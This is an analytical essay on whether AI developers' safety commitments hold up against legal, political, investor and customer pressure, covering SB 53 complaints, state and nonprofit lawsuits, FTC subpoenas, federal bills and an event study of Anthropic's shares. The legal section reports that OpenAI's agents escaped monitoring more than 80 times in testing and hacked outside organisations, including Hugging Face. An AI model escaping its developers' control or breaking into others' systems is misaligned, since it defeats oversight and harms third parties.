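The Midas Project has made the most direct allegations under SB 53. In February it accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Altman said was the first to reach OpenAI's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

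In September the group alleged at least three violations that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the reports on the major models released since then, including Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed those models under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

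This test checks only compliance with the framework's text, and anyone with the framework and the model reports can repeat it. It doesn't show why the tiers were missing. OpenAI might have been rushing a release, or two teams might each have assumed that the other framework applied.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then its models had broken into Hugging Face and the state was investigating, so the request is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its view of the law.

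California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with constant monitoring, while ignoring or missing signs that the models had escaped. OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

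This complaint does raise motive. Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state could win on the misleading statements without proving this, because the cause of the lapse doesn't affect whether an assurance about monitoring was false. The state may still have some evidence of pressure. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that The New York Times has seen emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing months before the hack.

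The case also shows that having the power to compel documents does not mean getting them quickly. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Internal drafts and schedules would reveal far more about motive. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified, and reports the spokesperson's claim that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office.

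The Florida Attorney General had already sued OpenAI in June under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The privacy group EPIC says the suit challenges the marketing of ChatGPT as safe. Three months later, the state asked the court to halt OpenAI's work on new models unless an outsider supervised it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November and that eight more states sued OpenAI in October.

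OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume without additional safeguards. If the lawsuit caused the pause, it was good for safety but a poor example of independence. We can't infer the cause from the order of events, since the hack was also a reason to stop.

The FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The same article, which relies on one unnamed person, reports that the FTC plans to compel top executives to answer questions. The agency could use the marketing materials to compare what a company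 advertised about its safeguards with what its staff knew.

The EU's AI Office has also requested information from both companies about agents that hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies, partly because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when some of these incidents happened.

### The nonprofits' suit of 12 November

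Public Citizen and three other nonprofits want a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing or deploying new AI models, which goes much further than a correction. They make this request in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

California's unfair-competition law lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks another law. The nonprofits list five practices they consider unlawful: AI self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control.

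Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to a health insurer's policy, which gives this part of the suit some support. Persuading a judge to freeze an industry will be much harder. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

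The suit doesn't depend on anyone's motive. Its opening consists mostly of the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a passage in Anthropic's share prospectus on the limits of insurance. Quoting these warnings is a reasonable way to show that the defendants knew of the danger. It also gives their lawyers a reason to advise against candid warnings, and a company that publishes less about its risks is harder to check.

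Companies can also be sued for slowing down. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit alleging that the companies coordinated a slowdown that may have harmed paying subscribers. If the suit reaches discovery, it could reveal records of contacts between rivals about pausing, which would help show whether one company's delay depended on another's.

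### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House has preferred promises to new rules. After a meeting with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. As Duball describes the four-point plan, the companies are to:

- adopt controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment;
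- give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems;
- undergo assessment by third parties;
- have an independent committee of the board review internal reports on the controls.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that ignored its oversight staff would therefore face no fine, and no official has the job of checking whether the board committee is independent. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC, the federal agency best placed to pursue a broken public promise.

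The Commitment could still acquire some legal force indirectly. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary schemes for protecting Europeans' data. If an AI developer advertised that it met the Joint Commitment but had never set up the committee, the FTC or a state could treat the advertisement as deceptive. The wording would matter because it is much easier to prove that a committee does not exist than that a control is not "robust". A developer that signed but made no further claims would be harder to pursue.

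### What the federal proposals would add

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three congressional proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three, would have replaced state laws on frontier AI.

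- **The FRONTIER Act**, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

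The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could be the most valuable addition for judging independence, provided they are allowed to read training schedules and records of decisions as well as test models. Approval before release would test whether a model is safe enough, so a company could pass with a framework it had rewritten entirely to please its investors.

### When the regulator is a source of pressure

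Requiring approval before release would also give the government far more leverage over developers than it has now. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10 per cent, withholding approval for one quarter would cost the company about $1.7 billion at its third-quarter sales rate, compared with the at most $25 million a quarter that the Pentagon contract was worth.

The government is a customer as well as a regulator. If the administration had held the power to approve new models, it could have responded to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms by delaying the next Claude model and citing incomplete tests. That retaliation would have been harder to expose than the supply-chain designation, which officials announced with public attacks on the company, because officials can delay an application without explaining themselves publicly.

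Pressure can also make a regulator too lenient. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" and has made deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to the firms' success. A government that needs AI companies to grow has a reason to approve a model whose safety is in doubt. The Commerce Department includes both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models, and the office that controls exports of advanced chips. Under all three bills, the new regulator would also answer to the Commerce secretary, whom the president can fire at will.

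Several people close to the industry and the administration have proposed more independent review of AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped design an independent body that would vet models and report to the SEC, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). Hassabis defended his own proposal for a body like FINRA by arguing that the government's emergency restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models showed the need for predictable procedures and expert review. His argument is stronger because it comes from a competitor, which might have been expected to welcome restrictions on Anthropic.

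Predictable procedures would help both companies and the public. If a regulator must publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and give written reasons that a court can review, outsiders can see when a delay doesn't fit the criteria. A president or a congressional committee would find it harder to punish an unwelcome decision if the regulator's leaders served fixed terms and its money came from a levy set by law.

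Laws that shield regulators from political pressure work only to the extent that courts enforce them. By statute, the president may remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats in March 2025 without alleging any of these. The FTC, which is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, is therefore less insulated from the White House than its founding law provides.

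Another objection is that voters can't easily remove officials who are shielded from politicians. An insulated body that relied on AI companies for money and expertise might also exchange political pressure for commercial pressure. Former government evaluators and other experts told the Associated Press that AI companies were already trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

SB 53 avoids part of the problem by giving officials little discretion. The company writes its own rules, and the attorney general has to persuade a judge that it broke them, so an official with a grudge can't simply withhold permission. The drawback is that the state can't insist on better rules.

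Having several enforcers also makes it easier to judge whether politics is driving a suit. Most state attorneys general are elected, and suing an unpopular industry can win votes. But Bonta is a Democrat and Florida's James Uthmeier is a Republican, and both sued OpenAI over safety within six months. Party loyalty is a poor explanation for both suits, though ambition might explain either. Bonta's office can also enforce OpenAI's restructuring commitments, which gives it knowledge of the company but also a second way to put pressure on it.

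Congress could reduce the conflict most directly by separating buying from regulating. It could bar officials who negotiate AI contracts from contacting the regulator about a supplier's pending model, and require the regulator to publish a record of any contact. If a model's approval stalled during a contract dispute, the company, a court and the public would at least have a dated record to examine.

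## How investors, customers and the public judge the claim

Regulators can order a company to hand over its policy drafts, but investors, customers and the public have to judge mostly from what the company publishes and what they read in the news. They don't need proof before they sell their shares or cancel a subscription, and their reactions also put pressure on the company.

### What Anthropic told investors

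People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement, Form S-1, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Lawyers therefore check an S-1 much more carefully than a chief executive's speech. They also have a reason to list every risk they can think of, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it disclosed.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's S-1, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Before the S-1 came out, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for signs that stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

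The table compares some of Amodei's public pledges with what Anthropic told investors in its S-1. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the "would stop" pledge from his November essay. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) is the source for the warnings about the Pentagon.

| Public pledge | What the S-1 told investors |
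|---|---|
| Anthropic will take as long as necessary to be confident that its models are safe. | Capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. |
| If Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". | Anthropic's success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. |
| Anthropic will not bend to political pressure. | The Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers may delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. |

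The statements in each pair are compatible, because a pledge describes what Anthropic would do and a risk factor describes what might happen to it. But the S-1 shows that Anthropic's leaders had thought about how resisting the government could harm the company, which makes the pledge to resist somewhat more meaningful. It also shows that they knew safety work might fall behind, and in the passage on capabilities, Anthropic does not promise investors that it would wait for that work to catch up.

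Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic told investors it would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but any wider slowdown had to include the whole industry. It also said it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for an industry agreement. The lawyers may have described the company as less cautious than it was, criticism may have changed its mind in November, or it may have known that OpenAI was slowing down too.

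Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing counts harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. The filing even lists the company's own statements about AI's dangers as a risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti wants a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering harms to everyone else, and he has an interest in the idea because he runs a register of such harms. His criticism is fair if the question is how dangerous Anthropic's products are, but someone studying the pressures on the company needs a list of the losses its leaders can foresee, which the filing provides.

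### Investors who cannot outvote the founders

Anthropic's founders control most of the general vote, and a trust chooses most of the directors. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson has complained that investors get little say, but she also thinks Dario Amodei's willingness to compromise will face a bigger test now that he has to answer to them.

Her complaint supports Anthropic's claim in one respect, because investors who can't replace the board can't order it to loosen a safeguard. For the same reason, a pension fund worried about catastrophic risk can't use its votes to demand a stricter one, though either kind of investor can still sell. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4 per cent on its third-quarter revenue, even though revenue had grown 45 per cent in three months.

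### An event study of the November delay

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 per cent on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced the training delay. Economists use an event study to estimate how much of such a movement comes from a piece of news. They subtract the return that the share would probably have had anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

expected return = α + β × market return

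Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1 per cent. Researchers normally estimate both from many months of earlier trading.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45 per cent that day. If α is 0 and β is 1, Anthropic's abnormal return was 15.86 − 1.45, or 14.41 percentage points. AI shares often move more than the market, but even a β of 3 would leave an abnormal return of 11.5 points. A good day for technology shares therefore explains little of Anthropic's rise.

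The delay is a natural explanation for the rise in Anthropic's shares, which were already up about 7 per cent at the opening, soon after the announcement. In *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports the view that stronger safety measures had made investors trust Anthropic more. 정 also suggests that people were buying because the shares had been cheap the week before.

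Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes most of that day's rise in Anthropic's stock to rumours of a breakthrough and a Reuters report that the company was planning an announcement about encryption. Shares in Palo Alto Networks also rose 10.1 per cent, Cloudflare 11.9 per cent and CrowdStrike 8.3 per cent. This supports Tangermann's explanation, because a weakness in encryption would give investors a reason to buy cybersecurity companies, but a six-week delay to a Claude model would not.

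Minute-by-minute prices would help distinguish between the two explanations. If most of the rise came between Amodei's essay and the Reuters report, the delay would be the better explanation. Even then, the weekend's rumours could have affected the opening price.

### Why one event on a new share proves little

Anthropic had been listed for only six trading days before the announcement, and the five daily returns from that period are far too few to estimate β or to know how large a movement is normal. The shares fell about 10 per cent over 20 and 23 November combined. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reports a further fall of 6.5 per cent on 24 November. The shares rose about 1 per cent the next day and 10.98 per cent on 27 November, according to *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (EconoTimes, 2026).

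If the 10 per cent fall was spread evenly over its two days, these five returns have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the abnormal return on 30 November was about two standard deviations. That would pass the conventional test if the standard deviation came from years of earlier data, because chance alone would produce a movement that large on only about one day in twenty. But a standard deviation estimated from five returns is so uncertain that the abnormal return would have to be about three standard deviations to pass.

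The comparison with 27 November supports the same conclusion without statistics. The Nasdaq rose 2.31 per cent that day, so Anthropic's abnormal return, assuming a β of 1, was 8.67 points before Amodei had announced anything. Inquisitr could find no clear cause for the fall on 24 November either, in *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Investors were still working out what the company was worth, and one analyst called that early fall "the real price discovery", according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026).

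An even bigger problem is that the delay's likely cost is too small to detect in the share price. If the next model raised revenue by 10 per cent, as assumed earlier, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion before the announcement, so a loss of that size should have moved the shares by less than 0.1 per cent, whereas they often move by 7 per cent in a day.

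Averaging over many events reduces the noise. To detect an effect of 1 per cent on a share this volatile, a researcher would need about 200 safety announcements. If the standard deviation falls to 2 percentage points as the share matures, about 16 would be enough. The researcher should also choose the announcements beforehand, including ones that attracted no attention.

Other news can distort an event study even when a company's shares have a long trading history. Google removed its pledge not to build AI weapons on 4 February 2025, the same day its parent, Alphabet, published its annual results. Alphabet's shares fell about 7 per cent the next day, after the results showed disappointing cloud revenue and a large increase in planned spending. An analyst who ignored the results would conclude that investors wanted Google to keep the pledge.

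Even a clean result would be hard to interpret. A fall in the share price after a safety decision would suggest that investors expected the decision to cost money, which would make the decision better evidence of independence. A rise could mean that they expected caution to attract customers, or that they thought the delay was too short to matter. The rise on 30 November is therefore weaker evidence of a large reputational gain than the headlines implied.

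Markets reacted differently to an earlier announcement. Bradley Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after four leading US AI companies endorsed a possible pause in September. Investors may dislike an industry-wide pause but not mind a short delay at one company. Two events can't establish that, but it would be a sensible hypothesis for the larger study.

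### The first day of trading

Amodei made his pledge not to bend on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares were offered at $83 and closed at $97.17, a rise of 17 per cent. The rise doesn't show whether investors believed the pledge. They may have bought because they trusted it, because they didn't believe it and expected profit to come first, or without having heard of it.

Anthropic's shares had no market price from before the pledge to compare with. Anthropic and its banks had set the $83 offering price the day before, and Inquisitr notes that underwriters typically price an offering below what they expect the shares to trade at. According to figures compiled by Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, the average American offering since 1980 has risen by roughly 19 per cent on its first day. Anthropic's rise was therefore ordinary, and most of the companies in that average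 had made no safety pledge.

The result also depends on the starting price. Someone who bought at the first public trade, at $111.50, had lost 13 per cent by the close. Three trading days later the shares were below $83. If the first-day rise showed that investors believed Amodei, the fall should show that they had stopped believing him, although he had not withdrawn the pledge.

### Customers after the Pentagon dispute

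Most consumers learned about Anthropic's usage policy when the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, and the next day Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of Claude rose 37 per cent on the Friday and another 51 per cent on the Saturday. It also estimated that people uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on the Saturday as on the Friday.

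These figures suggest that people reacted to the two companies' decisions, because the changes were large, sudden and in opposite directions. They don't show how many people left ChatGPT for good, because a small number can quadruple and still be a tiny share of hundreds of millions of users, and someone who deletes an app can keep the account. Claude was also already attracting new users, because Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl earlier that month.

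Businesses reacted less uniformly. Anthropic's executives told the court in March that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. They had reason to stress the damage because Anthropic was asking a judge to stop it. But Anthropic repeated the warning about lost customers in its S-1 seven months later, when it wanted to attract investors.

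Spending data from Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for American businesses, point the other way. The share of Ramp's customers paying for Anthropic's products rose from about 24 per cent in February to about 31 per cent in March. OpenAI's share stayed near 35 per cent, so the companies that started paying Anthropic did not, on the whole, leave OpenAI in protest. Anthropic had also gained about five percentage points in February, although the dispute did not become an ultimatum until the last week of that month. Ramp's customers include many technology firms, which may have wanted Claude mainly for programming.

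### When a lost contract wins customers

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $25 million a quarter to Anthropic. A standard Claude subscription costs $20 a month, or $60 a quarter, so about 417,000 new subscribers would replace the contract's revenue. Under the invented figures used earlier, Anthropic might also have lost $95 million from defence contractors, which would raise the number to two million. These are minimums because Anthropic pays for the computing capacity that subscribers use, and some of them would have signed up anyway.

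In the earlier formula for costly decisions, new customers are part of b, the gain from a better reputation. A larger gain makes the refusal weaker evidence that the company sacrificed anything.

The gain that matters is the one Anthropic expected when it refused, before downloads surged. Anthropic could have foreseen some good publicity, but it would have needed unusual confidence to predict enough new subscriptions to make up for the possible losses. A sales forecast from that week would show whether anyone at Anthropic had tried to predict this. Without one, the refusal remains fairly good evidence that its policy is independent. A second refusal of the same kind would be weaker evidence, because everyone in the industry now knows that the first one was popular.

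Customers' reactions may also have changed OpenAI's policy. On 2 March, Altman said that the agreement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Users were angry, but so were some of OpenAI's staff, and the company may have wanted the clearer wording anyway. If customers' anger caused the change, OpenAI did not adopt the new limit independently of commercial pressure.

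Decisions that annoy customers and attract no publicity are a better test. Parmy Olson reports that several developers and corporate advisers complained to her about Anthropic's rigidity, including how it retains customers' data. Few people would download Claude because of a data retention rule. If Anthropic can show that such a rule serves safety and that it turned down large customers who wanted an exception, b would be close to zero and the lost sales would be a real sacrifice.

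### Polls on trust in AI companies

The Pew Research Center, Gallup (with Bentley University) and YouGov each ran an American poll on trust in companies that make or use AI. YouGov ran its poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules.

| Poll | Sample and date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,410 adults, August 2024 | How much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59 per cent had little or none |
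| Gallup and Bentley | More than 3,000 adults, May 2025 | How much people trusted businesses to use AI responsibly | 31 per cent said "some" or "a lot", up from 21 per cent in 2023 |
| YouGov | 1,001 voters, July 2023 | Whether people trusted technology executives to regulate AI | 82 per cent did not |

Most respondents in all three polls were distrustful, but the polls measure different things. Gallup's question covers a bank that uses a chatbot as well as the company that built it. YouGov's is about who should make the rules, and someone could trust a company's intentions and still want the government to regulate it. Pew's is closest to the subject, although "responsibly" could refer to jobs, privacy or accuracy as easily as to catastrophic risk.

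None of the three surveys asked whether companies would put safety before profit, and none named Anthropic or OpenAI. All three predate the Pentagon dispute, so they show the general suspicion an AI company has to overcome, not how many people believe a particular claim of independence.

Polls about whether people worry about AI are an even poorer substitute for asking whether they trust AI companies' motives. Someone who trusts Anthropic's motives completely might still fear that its engineers will fail to control a powerful system. Another person might not worry because they consider the technology overrated, even if they think AI companies would drop any safeguard for money. A rise in worry could come from either more distrust or more impressive models.

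A better question would ask whether a named company would keep a safeguard that lost it a lot of money, drop it quietly, or drop it and say so. A random half of respondents would be asked about Anthropic and the rest about OpenAI. With 1,000 respondents, a difference of more than about six percentage points between the two groups would probably be real. "Don't know" should be one of the answers, since many people have never considered the matter.

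A poll could measure whether the public believes a company's safety policy is independent, but not whether it is. Few members of the public have read a safety framework, and most would probably distrust a careful company almost as much as a careless one if the two sold similar products. Public opinion matters more as a source of pressure, because politicians and customers respond to it.

### Distrust of safety advocates

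Bradley Olson argues that people who distrust AI companies also distrust safety advocates from inside the industry. Many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use free computing from the companies, or take money from funders concerned with human extinction. Some critics also think these organisations' work lacks substance. Some sceptics don't accept METR as a judge of Anthropic's competitors because of its ties to Anthropic.

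Some critics go further and treat safety proposals as a business strategy. White House adviser David Sacks has called the push for regulation "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have both argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, thought Amodei was sincere but expected the rules he proposed in September to help Anthropic's business in the long run.

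Baker's version is the most plausible because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. A company can benefit from a proposal it sincerely believes in, so the proposal's effect on rivals deserves separate scrutiny. The critics have interests too. Investors may own shares in competing companies, and many businesses want to keep using cheap Chinese models that new rules might restrict. Olson's article describes the views of investors, executives and officials, so it isn't evidence of what the wider public thinks about safety advocates.

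Some safety advocates have publicly opposed Anthropic, which also counts against the claim that they simply serve the companies. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke to them. Nolan reports that days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.
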